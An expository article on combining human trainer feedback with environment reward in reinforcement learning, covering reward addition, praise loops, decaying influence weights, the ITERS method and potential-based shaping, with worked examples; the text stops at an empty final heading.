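# Combining human trainer signals with environment reward in reinforcement learning

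## The two signals and what it means to preserve the task's optimum

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward normally comes from the task, such as a point for winning a game or a penalty for every second a robot takes to reach its goal. A person watching the agent can provide a second signal by pressing a button for "good" or "bad", speaking, or gesturing. Some researchers take this signal from the person's brain activity. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), a decoder uses an observer's brain activity to estimate whether the observer has just seen the agent make an error, and the agent learns from a weighted sum of that estimate and a sparse task reward.

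Adding a human trainer's signal to the environment reward can speed up learning, which matters when trials are expensive or dangerous. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) gives the example of a driving agent, which should not have to learn by crashing into road barriers. People often know roughly how a task should be done and can pass that on. But they also make mistakes, and an agent that learns from two conflicting signals may settle on behaviour that pleases the trainer but fails the task. Whether this happens depends largely on where the human signal enters the learning process.

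### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical description of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function R. The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the discounted sum of its future rewards. Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state.

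Many algorithms find a good policy by estimating action values. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. For an optimal policy these values, written Q*, satisfy the equation

Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ × (expected value of the best Q* available in the next state).

A task with two states shows how this works. In state A, the only action is "forward", which leads to B with a reward of 0. In B, "finish" ends the episode (one complete run of the task) with a reward of +10, while "back" returns the agent to A with a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, Q*(B,finish) = 10, Q*(A,forward) = 0.9 × 10 = 9, and Q*(B,back) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The best policy is to go forward and then finish. Going back is worth only 1.9 less than finishing, because the agent can still return to B and finish later.

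We now add a trainer and consider two cases. The careless trainer gives +1 for "forward" and is otherwise silent. There is nothing wrong with "forward", which is the only thing to do in A, but this trainer gives +1 every time, even when the agent has just gone back from B. The mistaken trainer gives +1 for "back" and is otherwise silent.

An agent starts without knowing Q* and has to estimate it from experience. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest current estimate. If it is always greedy, it may never discover that an untried action is better. A common remedy is ε-greedy choice, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise.

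Two standard algorithms differ in what they estimate. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. Both algorithms then move Q(s,a) part of the way towards a target, by a fraction known as the learning rate:

- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′,b), where the maximum runs over all actions b open in s′.
- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′,a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

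Q-learning therefore estimates the value of the best policy, regardless of how the agent acts, while Sarsa estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, including its exploration and mistakes. If the agent chooses "back" half the time it is in B, Q-learning still arrives at 9 for "forward" and 8.1 for "back". Sarsa arrives at about 7.56 and 6.81, because half of the visits to B lead to another lap.

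"Finish" is still the best action here, but a task's best action does not always stay best. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, give a three-state task in which one action is worth 75.8 and another 74.9 if the agent never explores. If the agent explores half the time, it makes a bad move later on the first route often enough that the second action becomes better, 58.8 to 58.6. The same reversal can happen when a trainer, rather than exploration, causes the occasional odd action.

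### Task reward and human feedback

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, use chess to explain what task reward is like. A typical formulation gives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. That reward is sparse, because almost no move brings any information, and delayed, because the agent must wait until the end of the game and then work out which of its moves mattered. It is also "flawless by definition": together with the transition probabilities, it determines which behaviour is best. This is a convention about what counts as success, and without some fixed standard there would be no way to say that a trainer's signal had misled the agent. A designer can still write a reward function that misses the real aim, and Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, point out how hard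 it is to anticipate every aspect of a complex task.

Human feedback has the opposite strengths. A trainer who sees a move has some idea of where it leads, so a single button press can convey a judgement about the long run, delayed only by the time it takes to think and press. But people also make mistakes, get bored and accept low standards. The results Knox and Stone had by then fit both the strengths and the weaknesses. They came from Tetris and from Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. Agents that learned from people alone did much better in the early episodes than agents that learned from task reward, but many of the latter overtook them with more training.

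Some of the flaws are systematic, which makes them worse than noise. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone attribute a problem they call "positive circuits" to trainers' bias towards giving positive reward. The problem arises when the agent discounts future human reward only lightly. The careless trainer is an extreme case of this bias. People also use the feedback button to steer the agent's next action, as Najar and Chetouani note, but the algorithm treats each press as an evaluation of the last action.

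*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) sets out several competing interpretations of a +1 from a person. It could be a label marking the action as right, a reward, or a statement that the action was better than the agent's usual behaviour. Under the last interpretation, praise should taper off as the agent improves, even if the agent keeps doing the right thing. The paper cites experiments with synthetic feedback in which convergence depended critically on whether the feedback matched the interpretation built into the algorithm.

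Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, regard human reward as closer to a noisy Q-value than to task reward, because it already takes the future into account. They state that only the task's reward specifies optimal behaviour, and that the human signal offers guidance without being an objective.

Many combination methods use a human-reward model, Ĥ(s,a), which predicts how the trainer would rate action a in state s. Knox and Stone introduced it in 2009 as part of TAMER, a framework for agents that learn from a trainer alone. A TAMER agent takes the action with the highest Ĥ. Fitting Ĥ is ordinary supervised learning. Whenever the trainer sends a non-zero signal h, the program adjusts the model to reduce the difference between h and the model's prediction. It makes no update when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may have looked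 away or left. In tasks with several time steps per second, a trainer cannot react to each action separately, so the program spreads each signal over the last few steps. The model can take many forms, provided it can learn incrementally and generalise to states the trainer has not judged. It should also be able to follow a trainer whose standards rise as the agent improves.

For that last purpose only the order of the predictions matters. Once a method adds Ĥ to rewards or Q-values, their size matters too, and the two scales have no natural relation. In the 2010 Mountain Car experiments, Ĥ lay between −1 and 1, while one version of the agent started with Q-values of about −120. The designer therefore has to choose an influence weight β that multiplies Ĥ. In the A–B task, a model that starts at zero and does not generalise between actions ends up with Ĥ(A,forward) = 1 for the careless trainer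 and Ĥ(B,back) = 1 for the mistaken trainer, with zero elsewhere in both cases. The zeros come from a lack of data, since neither trainer ever judged "finish".

### Where feedback can enter

In a value-based agent, rewards determine values, values determine a policy, and the policy determines each decision. Najar and Chetouani classify combination methods by the stage at which the human signal enters.

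**Reward.** The agent learns from R + βĤ instead of R. Knox and Stone call this reward shaping, but "reward addition" is less ambiguous because the older term also covers techniques with different guarantees. Everything the agent computes from the reward changes too, so it plans for future praise just as it does for future task reward. The agent that learns from brain signals also belongs in this category, though it uses the decoder's output directly.

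**Value.** The human signal modifies the action values, not the reward function. In Q augmentation, the agent uses Q + βĤ in place of Q both to choose actions and to compute the learning update.

**Policy.** The human signal changes the agent's action probabilities. Action biasing uses the same sum, Q + βĤ, but only to choose actions. In control sharing, the agent with some probability takes the action with the highest Ĥ, and otherwise chooses as usual. A third method derives one policy from task reward and another from feedback, then multiplies their probabilities. Najar and Chetouani call all such methods "policy shaping", while Zhang and colleagues use the term only for methods that treat feedback as labels of right and wrong actions.

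**Decision.** The person intervenes in the agent's current choice, for example by naming the next action or narrowing the available actions. The agent learns only from what happens when it follows the advice. It doesn't model the advice or change its internal variables directly in response to it. Researchers have used this method mostly with instructions, which come before the action, and less with evaluative feedback, which comes after it.

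The classification helps in navigating the literature, but to judge whether a method preserves the task's optimum, it is more useful to divide the methods by whether Ĥ enters the learning update. Q augmentation and action biasing use the same formula and differ only in this respect. Action biasing, control sharing and decision biasing all keep Ĥ out of the update. They can send the agent to the wrong places, but it still records the task's own reward there.

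### Three meanings of "preserves the optimum"

The claim that human input will do no lasting harm can mean at least three things, and a method may satisfy one of them without satisfying the others.

The strictest sense of preserving the optimum is policy invariance, which means that adding the human signal changes the reward function but leaves exactly the same set of best policies. This is a property of the two reward functions and doesn't depend on the learning algorithm. If it holds, an agent that solves the altered task perfectly has also solved the original, so the signal can stay at full strength indefinitely. Potential-based shaping, which rewards the agent for changes in a score assigned to each state, has this property under stated conditions. In the A–B task, policy invariance requires that "finish" remain the better choice at B after the trainer's reward is added.

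In a weaker sense, a method preserves the optimum if the human influence fades to zero. Knox and Stone required in 2010 that Ĥ's influence recede, with time or with repeated visits to similar states, so that the optimal policies stay unchanged. Their usual schedule multiplied the weight by 0.98 after each episode, which leaves about 13 per cent of it after 100 episodes and almost nothing after 500. They kept the weight constant for Q augmentation, so it lacked this protection. While the weight is large, the altered task may well have a different best policy, and the agent may spend a long time pursuing it.

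Fading the trainer's influence also does not repair the damage by itself. Suppose the mistaken trainer's reward has raised the learned value Q(B,back) above 0, and the agent has never tried "finish", whose estimate is still at its starting value of 0. If the trainer's weight then drops to 0, a purely greedy agent will keep choosing "back". Each lap shrinks the estimate for "back", but never as far as 0, so the agent never tries "finish". The agent recovers only if it continues to explore and learn after the trainer's influence has gone.

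The remaining meaning is that the agent learns its values from task reward alone, whoever picks the actions. Unlike Sarsa, Q-learning places almost no demands on how the agent behaves. Singh and colleagues explain that the agent must experience every action in every state infinitely often, and that technical conditions must also hold, such as a separate table entry for each Q-value and a suitable schedule of learning rates. The mistaken trainer could push the agent "back" nine times out of ten forever, and Q-learning would still converge to 10, 9 and 8.1. A trainer who picked "back" every time would prevent this, because the agent would never see the reward for "finish".

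In the nine-out-of-ten case, the agent's knowledge survives, but its behaviour remains bad while the trainer keeps choosing. Someone has to withdraw the trainer before the agent can act on what it has learned.

Sarsa requires more because it learns the value of the policy the agent actually follows. Singh and colleagues prove that it reaches the optimum under policies they call GLIE, "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". The agent must keep trying every action, but its choices must become greedy with respect to its own Q-values in the long run. An ε-greedy policy meets this condition if ε equals a constant below 1 divided by the number of visits to the state. A trainer who keeps choosing a fixed share of the actions violates it. So for this guarantee to hold, a Sarsa agent must keep Ĥ out of the learning update, and the trainer's influence on action choice must also fade.

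These theorems are limited in scope because Singh and colleagues leave out multi-step algorithms and function approximation, in which a compact formula replaces the table of Q-values. Knox and Stone's experiments used both, running the Sarsa(λ) algorithm with a linear model. For those agents, only measurements support the claim that human input does no lasting harm.

All three meanings describe where learning ends and set no limit on how long it takes. If the mistaken trainer chooses "back" on 99 of every 100 visits to B and the agent finishes on the other, an average episode lasts 200 steps instead of 2, but Q-learning's guarantee still holds. An agent that follows Ĥ alone has no guarantee, but it may still be well ahead for the first few dozen episodes. In 2010, Knox and Stone therefore scored each method on both its reward over a whole run of 500 episodes and its performance in the last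 100.

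## Adding human reward to the task's reward

Reward addition is the easiest combination to program, because it leaves the learning algorithm alone. After each action the environment returns its reward R as usual. The program then takes the human-reward model's prediction for the same state and action, multiplies it by the influence weight β, and gives the agent the sum

R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + βĤ(s,a).

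Q-learning or Sarsa makes its normal update with R′ in place of R. Suppose β is 2, the task gives a reward of −1 for the step, and the model predicts a human rating of +0.8. The agent receives −1 + 2 × 0.8 = +0.6, which it cannot distinguish from a task reward of +0.6.

An older method adds the trainer's signal directly to the task's reward, R, without using a model of human reward. The agent receives R plus the signal when the trainer presses a button, and R alone otherwise. According to *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), researchers at first used a person's criticism directly as a reward, but later work found it more efficient to treat the criticism as information about the policy.

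A trainer's button press reaches the agent only while the trainer is watching, so the same action in the same state may earn praise one day and nothing the next. A learned model of the trainer's feedback, Ĥ, supplies reward each time the agent repeats that action in that state, even long after the trainer has left. In Knox and Stone's 2010 experiments, Ĥ was fixed once the training session ended, so a trainer who disliked the resulting behaviour could not withdraw the praise.

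### What people do with a reward button

Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world in which people chatted and moved between virtual rooms. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe in *Cobot* how users trained it from May to October 2000. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as starting a word game, introducing two users to each other or keeping quiet. Any user could type a command to reward or punish it, and it also counted commands like "hug" and "spank" as weaker signals. Cobot credited all feedback that arrived before its next choice to the current action. Some of this credit was wrong, because Cobot also answered questions and users sometimes rewarded it for an answer. Cobot had no task reward, so the experiment cannot show how the two signals combine, but it does show what human feedback looks like over several months.

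Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and 3,171 of them, about one in twenty, received feedback. The feedback came from 254 users, of whom 218 responded 20 times or fewer. One user, "User M", responded 594 times. To keep frequent responders from dominating, Isbell and colleagues learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of the users in the room. For most users, the learned policy stayed close to random choice. User M liked one kind of word game, the "roll call", and the policy learned from M's feedback chose roll calls with probability 0.99.

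Cobot's average reward nevertheless fell over the five months, so by the usual measure it got worse. Isbell and colleagues give two reasons. Users' tastes changed, and in a community that valued novelty, an amusing feature could become irritating. Users also stopped giving feedback once Cobot behaved as they wished. User M and another dedicated trainer, User S, both gave less feedback as the experiment went on, even though Cobot had learned their preferences.

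If an agent adds the trainer's raw button presses to its task reward, the value of a correct action rises while the trainer is enthusiastic and falls once the trainer takes the action for granted and presses less often. If another action received a little praise early on and the agent has hardly tried it since, its estimated value stays high, and the agent may drift towards it. A model that treats silence as missing data avoids this particular problem.

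In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) observed that people training a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen tended to use the reward button to steer it. In *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal add that people changed how they taught as they formed an idea of how the learner worked.

In the A–B task, guidance of this kind from a competent trainer can have the same effect as the mistaken trainer's feedback. Suppose the agent has just gone back to A and the trainer presses "good" to mean "now go forward again". The program credits the press to the last action, "back", so the agent learns the opposite of what the trainer meant.

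Thomaz and Breazeal responded by changing the robot so that it could take guidance as well as reward. In a second user study, they found significant improvements on several measures of learning. That result supports giving the agent a separate input for guidance, but it doesn't show whether the remaining reward signal was then safe to add to a task reward.

In *Dynamic Reward Shaping*, Tenorio-Gonzalez, Morales and Villaseñor-Pineda (2010) had a user comment aloud while a robot performed a task, and their program translated the comments into extra reward. They expected the comments to be inconsistent and sometimes contrary to the goal. Even with fairly noisy comments, the robot learned faster than with conventional reinforcement learning. They also argue that learning still converges as long as most of the extra rewards in each state are consistent with the goal. Whether that condition is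 enough depends on what "consistent" means, because praise can do harm even when all of it is deserved.

### Loops of praise

Suppose an agent at B learns from R′ with the careless trainer, who praises every "forward". Finishing now is worth 10. If the agent goes back instead, it receives nothing for that step and then β for going forward, which is worth 0.9β because it comes one step later. It is then at B again and can finish for 10, which is worth 8.1 after two steps of discounting. One extra lap is therefore worth 0.9β + 8.1, which exceeds 10 when β is above 1.9/0.9, or about 2.11.

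If one extra lap is worth taking, so is the next, because the agent returns to the same choice. Above the threshold, the best policy under R′ is therefore never to finish, even though each individual piece of praise was correct. With β = 3, looping forever is worth about 14.2 in praise and earns no task reward, while finishing is worth 10.

The same calculation gives a threshold for each of the other trainers in the table below. Each trainer gives +1 for the actions listed and 0 for the rest, except where the table shows a penalty.

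| What the trainer does | Looping beats finishing when β exceeds |
|---|---|
| Praises "forward" (the careless trainer) | 2.11 |
| Praises "forward" and "finish" | 2.68 |
| Praises "back" (the mistaken trainer) | 1.90 |
| Praises every action | 1.11 |
| Praises "forward" and gives −1 for "back" | never |

The mistaken trainer is only slightly more dangerous than the careless one, because both add one unit of praise to each lap and differ only in that the careless trainer's unit comes a step later. Adding praise for "finish" helps less than one might hope, because the agent can collect it only once.

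A trainer who praises everything has the lowest threshold of all. This feedback contains no information about which action is better, so an agent that took the action with the highest Ĥ would have no reason to prefer any of them. But when the praise is added to the task's reward, the agent receives extra reward for every step it stays in the episode and loses that source of reward when it finishes. A bias towards positive feedback can therefore be ruinous in a method that sums predictions, even though it is harmless in one that only compares them.

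A higher discount factor γ makes the problem worse. For the careless trainer, the threshold is 10(1 − γ²)/γ, which falls from 2.11 at γ = 0.9 to about 0.20 at γ = 0.99. When γ is close to 1, the agent loses very little by postponing the +10, so a little praise per lap is enough to keep it going round. Designers usually choose such a γ for tasks where the reward comes late, which are also the tasks where they most want a trainer's help.

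In the last row of the table, the penalty for "back" cancels the praise for "forward", so the lap no longer yields a net reward. Potential-based shaping makes this cancellation exact for every loop.

The best-known case of such a loop involved a simulated bicycle and a reward written by the designers rather than given by a trainer. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used the Sarsa(λ) algorithm to teach an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts that the goal was 1,000 metres from the start and that one neural network kept the balance while another steered. A distant goal gives an untrained agent almost no reward to learn from, so Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for riding towards it. In their first experiments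 they did not penalise riding away, and the agent learned to ride in circles near the start.

A hypothetical example shows why. An agent earns 1 for every metre it moves towards the goal and loses nothing for moving away. Riding in a circle 60 metres across earns it about 60 per lap, while riding straight to the goal earns it 1,000 once. Ignoring discounting, circling earns more after 17 laps, and the gap keeps growing. If the agent also lost 1 for every metre it moved away, each lap would earn it nothing in total.

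As in the A–B task, each reward was reasonable on its own, since a cyclist should ride towards the goal. The mistake was in the total reward around the circle, which neither a designer nor a trainer sees when judging one movement at a time. The condition proposed for the voice-trained robot has the same problem. Every signal from the careless trainer supports the best action in its state, so the trainer would get a perfect score on a count of right and wrong signals.

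Even when β is small enough to rule out endless loops, added praise can change the optimal policy. In Mountain Car, each step gives a reward of −1 until the car reaches the goal. With β = 0.5 and no discounting, a step with the highest rating, +1, gives a total of −0.5, while an unrated step still gives −1. The agent will therefore prefer a fully praised route to an unrated one, even if the praised route is nearly twice as long. It still reaches the goal, so an observer might notice nothing wrong.

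### Letting the weight decay

If β shrinks towards zero, R′ approaches R, and the best policy under R′ eventually becomes the best policy for the task. In the A–B task, with a starting weight of 3 and Knox and Stone's factor of 0.98 per episode, the careless trainer's β drops below 2.11 after 18 episodes, and from then on finishing is the better choice.

If β shrinks only when episodes end, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will stay forever in the first episode in which it learns to loop, and β will never shrink again. Exploration or a limit on episode length has to break the loop. With ε-greedy choice and ε = 0.1, the agent randomly picks "finish" on one in twenty visits to B, so each of the 18 episodes may take about twenty visits. Reducing β after a fixed number of steps would avoid the problem.

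The values learned under the old reward stay inflated, and the agent needs time to unlearn them even if its estimate for "finish" is already correct. Suppose an agent has learned from the careless trainer with β = 3 until its estimates settled at 14.2 for "back" and 10 for "finish", and the designer then sets β to zero. The agent still prefers "back", but each lap now brings no reward and lowers the estimates a little. With Q-learning and a learning rate of 0.1, it takes about 40 wasted laps before "back" falls below 10 and the agent chooses to finish. In a larger task, the agent has to correct inflated values in every state from which it could once reach the trainer's praise, and it can do so only by revisiting those states or generalising from similar ones.

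Reducing the weight on the human reward gradually lessens this problem, because the agent's value estimates can adjust as the reward shrinks. But it also prolongs the period in which the agent learns for the wrong objective. The weight also falls at the same rate whether the trainer's advice is good or bad. Even if the trainer is always right, the advice counts for less in states the agent first reaches in episode 300, where it might still have helped.

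### When the task's reward is wrong

Designers who have got the reward wrong may want a person's feedback to change which behaviour is best, a change treated so far as damage. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) presents ITERS, a method for this case. It is based on the observation that recognising bad behaviour is often easier than writing a correct reward function. For example, someone who could never write a full reward function for driving can still see that a car is changing lanes too often.

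The user judges stretches of behaviour and not single actions, since one lane change is unobjectionable and five in a row are not. The method repeats the following steps:

1. The agent trains for a fixed number of steps, in the first round on the flawed reward alone.
2. The program shows the user the agent's ten best episodes, as measured by the current reward.
3. The user marks any stretch of unwanted behaviour and can explain the objection by naming a feature of the state, the actions involved or a simple rule, such as "more than five orders in a week".
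4. The program makes 10,000 variants of each marked stretch. It preserves whatever the explanation named, with a little noise if the feature is continuous, and randomises the rest.
5. A neural network trains on these variants to predict how many times the user has marked a stretch of that kind. In the next round the agent pays a penalty equal to this prediction multiplied by a weight λ.

The weight λ serves the same purpose as β. The printed formula adds the network's output to the reward, but the text describes a penalty, so the term must be treated as negative. The program first fills the network's training data with episodes from an agent fully trained on the flawed reward, all labelled zero, to give the network examples of behaviour nobody has complained about.

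Showing the user only the best episodes is sensible because any flaw in the reward should be easiest to see in the episodes that score highest on it. The explanations save effort by turning one complaint into thousands of training examples. They also shift some of the designer's work to the user, who has to name the right feature, since a wrong explanation would produce 10,000 wrong examples.

Gajcin and colleagues tested ITERS on three tasks, removing a penalty from the reward in each. In a 5×5 grid, the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for each step forward, but lost nothing for turning on the spot. An agent trained on that reward kept turning and never reached the goal. In a highway simulation, the reward covered speed and collisions but did not penalize changing lanes. In a stock-keeping task, it left out the cost of deliveries. For comparison, they trained a reference agent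 on the full reward, which ITERS never used.

| Task | What the simulated user marked | Weights tried | Best weight | Average number of marked stretches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Four turns in a row | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Highway | More than two lane changes in five steps | 0.5, 1, 2 | 2 | 123.33 |
| Stock-keeping | More than five orders in seven days | 0.01, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.34 |

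At the best weight, ITERS came close to the reference agent in all three tasks. The highway comparison uses the number of lane changes, because the agents' total rewards were too similar to show a clear difference. In the grid, the user had to complain only three times, since the bad behaviour always took the same form. On the highway, the agent could weave between lanes in many ways, so the user had to keep objecting. Although it needed few complaints, the grid agent still trained for a million steps (50 rounds of 20,000) in a world with 25 squares.

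The weight mattered a good deal. On the highway, weights of 0.5 and 1 failed to reduce lane changes enough within 50 rounds. In the grid, 0.2 worked more slowly than 0.1, and Gajcin and colleagues suspect that a strong penalty fell on every action and discouraged good behaviour too. They set the weights by hand, and the best values differed by a factor of twenty across tasks. Someone who did not know the true reward would have no reference agent to tune against and would have to judge each weight by watching the agent's behaviour.

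All the users in these experiments were simulated. Each one applied exactly the rule that the reward lacked, with no loss of interest, change of standard or marking errors. The results, averaged over three runs per setting, are good evidence that ITERS can correct an agent's behaviour when the feedback is correct. The experiments did not test whether people would give correct feedback, and the behaviour of Cobot's users gives some reason for caution. ITERS does cope well with users who, like Cobot's, stop giving feedback once they are satisfied, because the network retains the penalty. Users who are still dissatisfied can mark the same behaviour again to increase the penalty.

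Judging stretches of steps also creates a technical problem. The penalty depends on the last several steps, but the grid agent observes only its position, its direction and the goal. The same turn in the same place may therefore be penalized on one occasion and not on another, depending on the steps before it. This violates the assumption in the usual convergence theorems that the current state and action determine the expected reward.

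In the grid experiment, human feedback stops the agent from looping, by the same arithmetic that made the careless trainer's agent loop. Four turns return the agent to where it started. The flawed reward penalises every step towards the goal but not turning, so turning in circles is optimal. The user's penalties add up around the loop until looping is no longer optimal. A policy-invariant method would not have helped, because it would have left the optimal policy unchanged.

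The designer therefore has to decide which signal should take priority before choosing a method. The designer can't tell from the signals alone, because the agent can receive exactly the same numbers whether the trainer or the reward function is wrong. Suppose a trainer in the A–B task keeps praising "back". If the +10 for finishing is right, the trainer is mistaken, and β should stay below 1.9 or decay. But if the trainer has noticed that finishing breaks something the reward function ignores, β has to be above 1.9 for the correction to affect the final policy. It also has to stay there, because if β decays, the agent will go back to the behaviour that the flawed reward favours.

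Many real rewards specify some parts of a task correctly and others incorrectly. A driving reward, for example, may penalize collisions correctly but omit the discomfort of constant lane changes. A designer who trusts the trainer on comfort but not on collisions would want the human signal to take precedence for comfort and the environment reward to take precedence for collisions. R + βĤ cannot express this because it applies the same β to both.

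## Potential functions and human values added to Q-values

Adding praise to the task reward can trap an agent in a loop, because every lap pays again. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), known as its potential, and pays the agent for changes in the score. For a step from s to s′ the extra reward is

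F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

and the agent learns from R + F. Moving up to a higher potential earns a bonus and moving back down costs about as much, so going round in circles brings no profit.

Their theorem is that R + F has the same optimal policies as R, whatever numbers the designer picks for Φ. Klassen's (2016) lecture on the proof, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the conditions. The task must have finitely many states, and F must use the task's discount factor. If γ = 1, every policy must also be certain to reach an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where it earns no further reward. That state must have a potential of zero.

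### Why the bonuses cancel

To prove the theorem, follow the agent along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted bonuses:

- The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀).
- The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁).
- The third contributes γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).

The γΦ(s₁) that the agent gains on the first step is the amount it loses on the second, and the same happens at every later state. After N steps only the two ends of the sum are left:

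shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀) + γᴺΦ(s_N).

In a task that never ends, with γ below 1, the last term shrinks to zero as N grows. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change.

The same argument gives Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s), where Q′ is the action value under the shaped reward. Klassen points out that this holds for every policy, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. If an agent's shaped return is within one point of the best possible, its task return is too. This is useful because few agents reach the exact optimum in practice.

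In the A–B task, the careless trainer praises "forward", the only action in A. One potential based on this praise sets Φ(A) = β, Φ(B) = 0 and the potential at the end of the episode to 0. An agent that goes back from B to A earns a bonus of 0.9β, then loses β when it goes forward again. Discounted by one step, that loss is 0.9β, so it cancels the bonus for any β. Going back is still worth 8.1 and finishing is still worth 10, whereas with reward addition looping became the better choice once β passed 2.11.

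However, the potential distorts what the trainer meant. The trainer praised "forward" at A, but a potential defined only over states can only mark A as a good state. The agent therefore loses β each time it goes forward from A and receives a bonus when it goes back. These effects cancel over a full lap, but an untrained agent's first experience at B may be a bonus for the wrong action.

### States where an episode ends

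If an episode stops after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) doesn't vanish, and the agent can influence it through the state it ends in. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which the agent chooses between two endings from a state with potential zero. One ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, the shaped reward is 900 for the first ending and 109 for the second, so the agent prefers the first even though its original reward is lower. This happens for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.10.

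The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the bonus on the last step instead, but then nothing cancels the potential of the state before the last one. When a time limit cuts an episode short, the state where it stops also has zero potential for that episode, but it can keep its usual potential in others. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives zero potential at the end of an episode as the only requirement on the potential in tasks with finite episodes.

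The rule explains why the trainer who praises everything does damage. A constant potential of −β/(1 − γ), which is −10β at γ = 0.9, would produce a bonus of β on every step. Under the rule, the potential rises from −10β to zero when the agent finishes, so the bonus on the last step should be 10β, equal to all the praise the agent would have collected by going on forever. The trainer gives only β for finishing. The missing 9β outweighs the task's reward of 10 once β exceeds 1.11, the threshold found earlier for this trainer. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note more generally in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding the same constant to every reward can change the best policy if the potential is not zero where episodes end.

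### What the converse covers

Ng and his colleagues also proved a converse. If an extra reward cannot be written as a difference of potentials, adding it changes the best policy for some choice of transition probabilities and reward function. Müller and Kudenko likewise note that, without assumptions about the task's rewards and transitions, only potential-based rewards are sure to leave the best policy unchanged.

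A signal that doesn't come from a potential function can still be harmless in some tasks. No potential function produces the careless trainer's raw praise. "Finish" earns no praise, so Φ(B) would have to be 0. "Back" earns none either, so Φ(A) would also have to be 0, and then "forward" could not earn any. Yet with β = 1, "finish" remains the best action under this praise. If the reward for finishing were 4 instead of 10, the same praise would make looping optimal. A designer who knew the size of the final reward could use the praise safely, but would also have less need of a trainer.

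The converse also applies only to extra rewards for single steps. It does not rule out other ways of using human judgement, such as changing how the agent uses its values to choose actions.

### A potential is a first guess

Potential-based shaping turns out to be equivalent to something much simpler. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two Q-learning agents with the same sequence of experiences. The first starts with all its Q-values at zero and receives the bonuses. The second receives no bonuses, but starts with Q(s,a) = Φ(s). Suppose that at some point each of the second agent's values is larger than the first agent's by exactly Φ(s), as it is at the start. The second agent then computes its error as

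r + γ max(Q(s′,b) + Φ(s′)) − Q(s,a) − Φ(s),

where Q stands for the first agent's values. The potential Φ(s′) is the same for every action b, so it can be moved outside the maximum, which gives

r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a).

The part in square brackets is the bonus, so this error equals the first agent's. Both agents therefore change their values by the same amount, and the gap between their values stays at Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Greedy, ε-greedy and soft-max choice (which favours actions with higher values without always taking the highest) depend only on the differences between the values in a state, so the two agents behave identically. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa and to versions of these algorithms with eligibility traces, which pass each error back to earlier steps.

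Because of this equivalence, a bad potential is only a poor first guess at the Q-values. It does no permanent harm, since Q-learning's convergence guarantee holds for any starting values, but it can slow learning. Wiewiora warns that if the starting values are too low, the time an agent needs to find a goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the size of the task. Optimistic starting values keep the growth polynomial in tasks without randomness.

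For the careless trainer's potential with β = 3, the equivalent agent starts with Q(A,forward) = 3 and both values at B equal to zero. If it chooses "back" on its first visit to B, the estimate for "back" rises above zero because A's estimated value is high. A purely greedy agent will then never try "finish", so it misses the optimal policy even though the shaped task has the right optimum.

### What a good potential looks like

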